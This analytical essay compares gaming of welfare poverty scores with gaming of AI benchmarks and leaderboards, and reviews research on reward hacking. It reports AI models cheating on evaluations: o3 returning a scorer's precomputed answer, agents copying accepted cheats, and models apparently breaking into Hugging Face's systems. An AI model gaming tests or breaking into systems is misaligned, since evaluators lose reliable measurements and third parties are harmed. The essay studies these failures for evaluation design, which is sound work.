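Leaving out the traits that people can most easily change is simple to explain and needs no model of their behaviour, but some of these traits are among the most informative. In Kenya, a phone's average battery level was one of the better predictors and was also easy to change. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated rules without the behaviours that were easiest to change, the rules became less open to gaming but sometimes less accurate, and in extreme cases had no useful predictors left. Reducing the weight on a trait, instead of removing it, keeps some of its information.

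Adding more traits is a risky alternative where officials are corrupt. Niehaus and colleagues (2013), as summarised in the 2020 version of Björkegren and colleagues' paper, found that extra poverty indicators can then make targeting worse because they make it harder to check whether a household qualifies.

### Random audits

Audits raise the cost of lying without any change to the formula. Suppose a false answer costs a household nothing, the benefit is worth 60, and officials check one household in ten. A household that lies keeps the benefit nine times in ten and pays a penalty P the other time. It will be deterred only if

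0.1 × P > 0.9 × 60

which requires a penalty above 540, nine times the benefit. If officials checked half of all households, a penalty of just over 60 would be enough, but the checks would cost five times as much.

Poor families can seldom pay large fines. Georgia's penalty, the loss of benefits for at least a year, is easier to enforce but can fall on a family that made an honest mistake. Audits also catch only false answers, so a household that has really sold its gas cooker will pass. Their main advantage over a secret formula is that officials have to conceal only whom they will visit next, which a family can't work out even if it knows every weight.

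### Refitting the formula

Many organisations refit their rules periodically to try to keep up with gaming. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case with three traits in which this failed badly. An ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it and 4,198 once people responded. Refitting cut the error to 1,491, but people adjusted again, and the next refit raised it to 4,215. After a thousand rounds the rule was still swinging between good and bad weights. A rule built to resist gaming had an error of 6.86 from the start.

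They chose those numbers to show how much harm gaming can do. In simulations using the costs they had measured in Kenya, refitting nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then became somewhat worse.

For a poverty score, a round may take years, because the government has to measure how much a new sample of households consumes. If the government refits the score to a survey in which people have nothing to gain from their answers, as Colombia now does, the weights keep up with changes in living standards, but a trait that applicants routinely misreport regains its full weight each time. To learn how far applicants' answers have drifted from the truth, the government would have to measure some applicants' consumption and compare it with what they wrote on the form.

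## Do AI developers and AI systems exploit the tests they know?

Both AI developers and AI systems exploit the tests they know. An AI developer is in much the same position as Colombia's mayors, because it can alter what the test measures by choosing which version of a model to submit and what data to train it on. An AI system can exploit the scoring, for example by finding the answers that the scoring program uses. How often this happens varies widely. In one set of experiments, the same model cheated in 4 percent or 94 percent of cases, depending on what it had seen its teammates do.

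### Llama 4 and the voters of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. On the scale it uses, the chance that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52 percent.

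In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1,417, which put it second on the leaderboard. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the version people could download was different. The organisers then published more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder (2025), these showed the experimental version giving longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. The organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reports that when the organisers tested the released version, it ranked behind older models such as GPT-4o.

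Meta doesn't seem to have broken an explicit rule. According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had used the word "experimental" in the model's name. But the score in the announcement came from a different version of the model than the one people could download. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him, but adds that he had had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known this first-hand.

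### Picking the best of 27 private versions

Meta had also tried many versions before the release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million Arena contests and found that developers could test unreleased models privately without publishing all the scores. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, but none from university labs. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

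Picking the top-scoring version raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If a developer tested 27 equally good versions with that margin, the luckiest would on average score about 21 points too high. Students who retake an exam after narrowly failing benefit from luck in the same way.

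The two sides disagree about how large the gain is in practice. Singh and colleagues describe their simulations inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The organisers, who now call the site Arena, replied that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say this gain shrinks to nothing as new people vote.

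They are right that luck doesn't survive a fresh round of voting. But some versions also suit the Arena's voters better than others, and a developer that picks the version voters like best keeps that advantage. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of another model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097 with nine models ranked between them, although their margins of error overlap slightly. The organisers approve of such selection because it helps developers find their best model. That is true only if the version voters prefer is also the best for other uses, which Llama 4's emoticons give us reason to doubt.

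The organisers also deny favouring anyone. They say that any developer can test as many versions as the site has room for, and that this policy has been public since March 2024. Neither side is neutral, since most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. Willison objected that the organisers' first reply didn't address the main issue, that developers could test dozens of models and publish only the best score. The organisers have since said that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, they will mark the published score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. This corrects for scores that were high by luck, but not for versions designed to please voters.

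Developers can also train on what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers used Arena data for 70 percent of a model's final training material, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. The organisers point out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the gain might be smaller with human voters.

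### How test questions get into training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text from the web, which can easily include a public test and its answers. This can happen by accident, such as when a web page quotes the questions or a code repository stores a copy. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. A developer can also write practice questions that resemble the test, and training on them can raise the score even if the model never sees the real questions.

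*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how much four public base models, which had been through only the first, general stage of training, had memorised. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. They counted another question as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question and its official answer, and neither had been in the input. They recalculated each model's average over 20 tests, marking every leaked question wrong. The last column gives the share of problems leaked from HumanEval, a widely used programming test.

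| Base model | Average score | With leaked questions marked wrong | HumanEval problems leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | 9% |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | 7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 74% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | 96% |

After the adjustment, ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, drops from first place to last, and its HumanEval score falls from 100 percent to under 4 percent. The adjusted score is too harsh a measure of ability, since the model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. But the strict matching rule also misses questions that a model remembers only loosely. The results can't show whether Baidu knew the questions were in its data.

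The same researchers found signs that another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had information about tests it should not have seen. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, though the task doesn't mention them. A musician might guess similar ranges, because choirs have conventional ones. The comparison with the previous model, Kimi K3, is better evidence. Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned apparent hidden rules while solving nine of 63 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in only one.

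Leaked test questions don't necessarily change which model comes first. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares 47 public models' scores on the original questions from four tests with their scores on reworded versions. Most models' scores were inflated by similar amounts, so their order seldom changed. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but not for a regulator with a fixed pass mark, because equal inflation lets more models pass. A density test would miss this inflation, just as it misses households that all hide the same number of points.

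### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks based on real problems in 12 public software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers widely used it to report their progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "flawed".

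OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that many tests reject correct work. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, could not solve reliably, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). One task's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned. The 82 tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model with no prior knowledge of the benchmark would struggle to score much above 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

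The other reason is that the models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI used one AI model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some original fixes or task descriptions. This matters most for the faulty tasks, because a model that can reproduce the original fix can supply the function name that the tests require. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task left out, which it had apparently learned from the project's release notes.

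Knowing the release notes is useful to a programmer, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone put them in the training data to raise the score. But near the top of the scale, a higher score could reflect either more skill or a better memory of these projects. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder leaks. OpenAI has since examined SWE-Bench Pro further and now estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken.

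### Chips designed to an export limit

Companies also design products to fit numerical limits in law. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded a certain processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which could do the same calculations but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

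Nvidia complied with the law and described the chip accurately. One purpose of publishing a limit is to tell companies what they may sell. Nvidia resembles a family that gives up its gas cooker rather than hiding it. But the A800 kept much of the capability that the government wanted to restrict, so the measure had changed more than the capability it stood for. In October 2023 the government dropped the condition on data exchange, and its new rules covered the A800.

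### Do AI models bunch below compute thresholds?

Some laws place extra duties on developers whose models take a lot of computation to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer could avoid these duties by stopping its training run slightly early, so models might bunch just below the thresholds.

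Nobody seems to have published a measurement of such bunching. It would be hard to detect because developers often keep their training computation secret, and an outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two can put a model on the wrong side of the line. There are also few models near either threshold. Suppose 20 were close enough to count, with 18 below and 2 above. McCrary's formula would give a θ of −2.2 with a standard error of about 1.6, which isn't statistically significant. The split would look striking in a simple count, but only if we assumed that models would otherwise be spread evenly. We therefore don't know whether developers are avoiding the thresholds.

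### How training can produce gaming without intent

An AI system can learn to exploit a test even if its developer wants it to do the task honestly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. If an attempt passes because of a fault in the scoring program, training reinforces it like any other success.

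Suppose one attempt in 100 exploits such a fault and always passes, while honest attempts pass 20 percent of the time. If the next version of the model produces the same mix as the attempts that passed, then

new odds of exploiting = old odds × (pass rate when exploiting / pass rate when honest)

The odds that an attempt exploits the fault are five times higher after each round, so the share of attempts that do so rises from 1 percent to 5, 20, 56 and then 86 percent. If honest attempts passed 90 percent of the time, the share would still be below 2 percent after four rounds. Real training is more complicated, partly because the model's honest attempts improve too, but the example shows why gaming should spread fastest on tasks the model can't yet do properly.

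*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some harmless examples. An early system trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. More recently, OpenAI used a scoring model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The scoring model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so later models kept mentioning them. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted this, and we need not assume that the models did either.

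There is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases, and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The survey warns against generalising from these figures because they come from one family of models and one set of tasks.

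### How often do AI systems exploit their tests?

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 in two sets of tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on general software tasks and about 30 percent of runs on AI research tasks. METR thinks the difference may be because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. If so, o3 was like a Colombian official who had received the formula. But the research tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure.

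In one research task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it found and returned the answer that the scoring program had already calculated. METR asked it ten times whether its plan was what the user intended, and it said no every time. So a lack of understanding doesn't explain this case, though it might explain the circling boat.

Instructions made little difference to how often o3's first response contained a plan to exploit the scoring. METR tested this by giving o3 another task 20 times with each of several wordings.

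| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to exploit the scoring |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With only 20 runs each, the differences could easily be due to chance. METR chose a task on which o3 often cheated, so these rates are much higher than its average.

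Deciding what counts as cheating can be hard. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, avoids the problem by using programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An honest solution can't pass, so every pass involves cheating. The leading models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more. However, these tasks measure what a model does when an honest solution is certain to fail, which isn't the case for most real tasks.

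Findings on whether stronger models cheat more are mixed. Rogero reports that Claude models were an exception to the pattern in *ImpossibleBench*, and that a different benchmark found less reward hacking in more capable models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests models on 21 games with planted opportunities to cheat, and finds that a model's behaviour in one setting doesn't predict its behaviour in another. A single cheating rate for "AI systems", or even for one model, would therefore mean very little.

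Some cheating is hard to tell from ordinary resourcefulness. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. According to Rogero, the reviewer judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer at work might sensibly do the same, but a score obtained this way is weak evidence that the model can fix a new bug. A much clearer case came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

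### When cheating makes the result unusable

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much cheating can distort a measurement. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts that involved cheating.

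| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, and leaving the cheats out removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR said it didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other benchmark results, which OpenAI had supplied, and the general trend in AI progress.

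METR also warns against being reassured if a later model appears to cheat less. The model may have learned to avoid detection, just as bunching can disappear from poverty scores while people still give false answers.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Many AI systems now work as agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, often in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Vaid registered the plans in advance and ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

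Seven percent of agents working alone broke the rule. Vaid then put agents running the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, into teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. The share that cheated was 4 percent when the record contained only honest work and 94 percent when it contained a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted.

In the first round, 33 percent of the team agents cheated, even though the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. The sentence did not explain how to cheat. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

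An accepted cheat could influence other agents by suggesting that the system permits cheating or by showing them how to do it. Vaid separated these effects by changing only the label. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent, which was still most of them. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves, so catching a cheat does limited good if the record still shows other agents how it worked.

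The effect carried over to new work, at least for a while. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on their next problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39 percent cheated, not much above the 32 percent. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so the habit did not always persist.

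Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent still copied an accepted one.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. This doesn't establish a general difference between companies, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show that cheating can spread quickly under these conditions, but not how often it spreads in ordinary use.

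### Telling gaming from real improvement

A very high score on a public test can also mean that the model is good at the task. One way to check is to test it on new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic on which the best models were already close to full marks. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, but the strongest did about as well as before, so they could do the arithmetic. The DeepSeek and Hy3 base models likewise kept nearly all of their scores when researchers counted answers to leaked questions as wrong.

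The answer is often mixed. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also repeats an earlier experiment that changed 89 programming tasks and updated the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 percent of the original tasks and 62.5 percent of the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. Both models kept more than four-fifths of their original scores, so most of their success didn't depend on those exact tasks. The drop may be due to familiarity with the originals, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. Giving both versions to a model that finished training before the originals were published would help separate these explanations, since it could not have memorised either.

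## How far does evidence about people apply to AI systems?

Colombian officials lowered poverty scores without making anyone poorer, and o3 raised its test scores without doing the work. But mayors and language models differ in so many ways that this resemblance proves little by itself. To infer anything about AI evaluations from welfare scores, we need an argument with four premises:

1. A decision depends on a proxy, such as a poverty score or a test result.
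2. Some actor gains if the decision goes a particular way.
3. That actor can change the proxy more cheaply than the thing the proxy stands for.
4. The actor learns how to change it.

None of these four conditions requires the actor to be a person, and if all four hold, we should expect the proxy to change while what it is meant to measure stays the same.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, give a similar account of cases from government, biology and machine learning. In the case of the rats, the French colonial government in Hanoi started a campaign against them in 1902 and later paid residents one cent per tail. Soon rats without tails were running around the city, and some people were breeding rats to sell the tails. These residents knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues argue that a measure can be gamed without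 anyone doing so knowingly. If a system keeps whatever scores well, random variation will eventually produce the easiest way to score well. They expect this more often in complex systems, which offer more ways to raise the score without achieving the goal it stands for, but acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

### Which premises does the evidence support?

The evidence from Colombia supports all four points. The score decided who could get benefits, and the jump at the cutoff of 47 was larger where the last election had been close, which suggests that what mayors stood to gain mattered. Changing one answer could make a family eligible without making it any poorer. The jump appeared in the year after officials received the formula for the score.

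Other countries provide better evidence for individual premises. In Indonesia, television sales held steady while reported ownership fell, so people evidently found it much easier to change an answer than to give up a television. In Georgia, scores bunched at the cutoff where payments dropped most, but not at cutoffs with smaller drops.

The evidence from AI systems is strongest on how gaming is learned. Camacho and Conover could only compare the years before and after knowledge of the scoring formula spread. Vaid controlled what each AI agent saw, and found that agents cheated far more often after seeing a cheat that had been accepted than after seeing honest work.

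We have much less evidence about what AI developers and systems gain. Meta tested many private versions on Chatbot Arena and university labs tested none, as we would expect if those with more to gain try harder. But Meta also has far more money and more models to test.

A model usually doesn't gain from a test score the way a family gains from an eligibility score. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) sets three requirements for a real incentive: the agent must be able to observe it before acting, payment must depend on a verified outcome, and the reward must affect the agent's options or payoff when it decides. Telling a model in a prompt that it will be rewarded meets none of these requirements, though it may still change what the model does. For most models, the nearest equivalent to a gain came before the test, when training made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

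### How training differs from a household

A household usually gives one interview and risks a penalty if it lies, while a training process can make millions of attempts with little penalty for failure. Suppose a trick turns up by accident once in 100,000 attempts. A single household almost certainly won't find it, but a million training attempts will include about ten examples. Colombia's millions of interviews must have included lucky accidents too, but a family that qualified because a clerk misread its form wouldn't have known why, and it seldom had another interview in which to try the same thing. Training makes a successful trick more likely in every later attempt. This difference should make gaming more common among AI systems than among households.

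People also have to learn something about a rule before they can exploit it, whereas training can fit a model to a rule that nobody has disclosed or even noticed, as when OpenAI's models learned to mention goblins. This is another reason to expect more gaming from AI systems, but only if the score affects training or helps the developer choose between versions. If a model takes a test once and the developer never sees the result, that result can't have shaped the model, though the model may still score too high because it trained on similar tests.

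Millions of Colombian records could show a sudden drop at one score, but a regulator with results for a few dozen models is unlikely to see one. The regulator may still be able to find gaming by experiment, because a tester can give the same model the same task many times under different instructions, as METR did with o3. Families can't be tested this way because they can't be interviewed as often and, unlike the model, would remember earlier interviews.

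### Punishment and need

A government can prosecute a mayor who falsifies records, and it can similarly sue or fine an AI developer. It is less clear how it could punish an AI system. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Kolt points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison may not deter them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that the law would first need to attribute the actions to an identifiable agent with stable goals. This is difficult when a company can run thousands of copies of a model and replace them all a month later.

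AI systems face no personal penalty for gaming a test, which should make gaming more common among them than among people. But developers can retrain a model that cheats, an option that doesn't exist for human officials. The threat of punishment may also matter less than it seems, since it didn't stop officials in Colombia from gaming eligibility scores.

Kolt also argues that human agents often do harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often do harm through incompetence. A customer service system that misstates a company's refund policy may simply have received an unfamiliar question. If we treat every suspicious result as gaming, we will overestimate how common gaming is.

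The moral difference affects how much harm gaming does, not how often it happens. A Colombian family that lied to lower its score from 48 points to 47 may have been as poor as its neighbours who qualified honestly. A model has no comparable need for a pass, and if it games a safety test, other people bear the risk. The closest parallel to the needy family is a capable model that passes a faulty test only because it remembers the answer. The model's ability can excuse some inflated scores on tests of ability, but it is a poor excuse on a test of whether the model follows the rules.

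### Four types of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from a goal. Only one of them involves an actor working against the person who uses the measure.

The simplest type is regressional. Selecting for a high score also selects for luck and for whatever else the score gets wrong. If a developer tests many versions of a model, and both luck and quality follow a normal distribution, then

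expected quality = average + r × (score − average)

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If half the variation is luck, a version that scores 20 points above the average is probably only about 10 points better. Colombia had errors of this type before anyone gamed the formula, such as the prosperous family that qualified in the village McGee studied.

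In the extremal type, the proxy works over the usual range but fails beyond it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that under-reads winds stronger than it was built for. SWE-bench Verified is similar, because near the top of the scale a higher score depended increasingly on passing faulty tests. The Colombian cutoff gave officials little reason to push scores to an extreme, because a score of 47 was as good as a score of 5, whereas developers competing on a leaderboard have reason to keep raising their scores.

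Optimizing a measure too hard may be useless, or it may make things worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that which of these happens depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are relatively common. We can't learn from welfare records how common such gaps are in an AI test.

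In the causal type, the person using a measure changes what produces it. A teacher who trains students in exam technique may raise their marks on two tests but weaken the connection between those marks and what the students know. A developer does much the same when it uses a benchmark to guide its work and trains a model on similar questions.

Hidden cows, altered Sisbén forms and reward hacking all belong to the adversarial type, in which someone or something with a different aim exploits the measure. Within this type, Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases where the motive already existed from cases where an incentive created it. Colombia's government used the score to choose families, and mayors who already wanted votes found that it could help them. Training an AI system with rewards is closer to Hanoi, where the government created the motive by paying for rat tails. Colombia could take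 the database away from the municipalities and keep the score, but a developer can't take the reward out of reinforcement learning, because the system learns from it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that it is defined by who is involved, while the regressional and extremal types are defined statistically. The mixture of cases in the last paragraph supports this. Still, the classification helps to show that we need evidence about people only for the adversarial type, where it matters whether an AI system behaves like a mayor. Luck inflates the best of many scores whether the candidates are models or students, and we can calculate by how much without knowing anything about motives.

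### The best case for learning from human institutions

Economists describe a principal-agent problem as one where a principal relies on an agent whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe. The usual remedy is a contract, but no contract covers everything. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that the rewards developers give AI systems are incomplete for largely the same reasons contracts are. Designers can't foresee every situation, writing rules for all the situations they do foresee would take too much work, and they can't reward behavior they can't verify.

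This argument is stronger than comparing the minds of officials and machines, because the reasons mostly concern the limits of the person who writes the rule. Those limits remain whether a person or an AI system has to follow it.

Contract theory also warns that when a job has one part that is easy to measure and another that isn't, strong rewards for the first draw effort away from the second. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who suggest that a fixed salary may be better for teachers than pay tied to test scores. By the same reasoning, a developer may get a better model by rewarding easily measured results less strongly. Frankel and Kartik give similar advice about manipulable data, based on a different argument.

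But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why people may game less than machines. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention the vase in her path. She walks round it because she would be ashamed to break it or expects to be blamed, billed or fired if she does. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. In their view, an AI system would need both to predict what a community would condemn and to treat that condemnation as something to avoid. METR found that o3 could tell that its plan was not what the user intended but had cheated anyway. If shame and the fear of blame restrain most people, the rates of gaming in welfare programmes may underestimate how much an AI system without those restraints would game.

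Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that people have their own aims while an AI system gets its goal from its designer, which seems to be a critical difference. They reply that a conflict of interest still arises once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, because the system then pursues the reward at the designer's expense.

### Doubts about the analogy

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that the large literature on human agents gives little support to fears of an AI catastrophe. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, checked whether that literature could bear the weight. They found several problems:

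- The agent is seldom more capable than the principal. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's.
- Most models assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, which rules out unpleasant surprises from the start.
- The results depend heavily on details, so a finding about one kind of contract may not apply to another.
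- The models usually assume that courts will enforce the contract.

Stuart Armstrong argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that human agents also betray their principals when they can get away with it, so the literature is reassuring only if institutions can catch and punish AI systems too. Hanson replied to Carlier and Davidson that critics could accuse any theory of making unrealistic assumptions, and that those who think AI is radically different should have to show it.

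These objections are stronger against economists' models than against records of what people did. Colombia's planners apparently didn't expect people to ask for a lower housing stratum, since they had no controls to stop it, but people did ask, and the planners recorded it. Enforcement was also weak under the first Sisbén, which makes it a better guide to Armstrong's worry than a well-supervised programme like Uruguay's. But we can't use the records to answer the objection about capability. Mayors knew more about their own towns than the central government did, but they weren't cleverer than everyone who might check their work. If an AI system were cleverer than everyone who might check it, the welfare cases would probably understate the problem, and we can't estimate by how much.

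Researchers may also see human motives in AI systems that aren't there. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on whether AI systems secretly scheme with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They warn against repeating the mistakes of the ape researchers, who attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. A single transcript of a model planning to cheat is an anecdote of this kind. A measured difference between two conditions is better evidence, and we can use it without deciding whether the model wanted anything.

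### Predictions that carry over

If the argument is sound, some of the patterns in welfare records should also appear in AI evaluations. Each pattern also has an explanation other than gaming, which a researcher would need to rule out.

| Pattern in welfare records | What to look for in AI evaluations | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores bunch at the cutoff, but first scores don't (Georgia) | Final results just past a pass mark more often than first results | Developers really improve a model until it passes, then stop |
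| The jump appears after the formula spreads (Colombia) | Scores that fall on new versions of a test, mainly for models trained after the original came out | The new questions are harder |
| The jump is larger where the election was close (Colombia) | Larger falls on tests that companies advertise than on similar tests they don't | Advertised tests attract more discussion online, so more answers leak by accident |
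| Thousands of families have the same answers (Colombia) | Models that repeat mistakes in a test's official answers | The mistake is an easy one to make |

The drop in scores on new versions of a test is the easiest effect to check, because it takes only a second set of questions and, for comparison, an older model that can't have seen the first set.

Bunching is harder to check because researchers would need the results of every attempt, including those that developers never published. It should also depend on how scores are inflated. If each extra point takes effort, a developer has a reason to stop just past the threshold. But a training process that rewards every extra point can keep raising scores beyond it, so it could inflate them a great deal without any bunching.

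Colombian municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers had slightly smaller jumps, and Camacho and Conover also found that they held a smaller share of their interviews before elections. Holding interviews then was legal, so scrutiny may discourage opportunism as well as fraud. AI developers are also allowed to test many versions of a model privately. If scrutiny affects them in the same way, we would expect them to submit fewer versions to a leaderboard that publishes every result than to one that lets them choose which results to publish.

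## Can secrecy or redesign protect AI evaluations?

Colombia could hide the points behind its poverty score, but not the questions or the interview itself. People who test AI systems can try to hide the questions, the scoring rule and the fact that a test is under way. Hiding the questions works fairly well if few people see them and nobody gets many attempts. Hiding the scoring rule makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in it. Hiding the test itself is much harder, because current models can recognise almost any conventional test. Tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise, but developers have most of the transcripts.

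### Who sees a held-out test?

FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, shows that an AI company can have access to test problems that are hidden from the public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark has 338 problems, 12 of which are public. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for and owns the original 300 problems. OpenAI can read all of these questions and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch set aside. Epoch can test any company's models on the 300 problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else.

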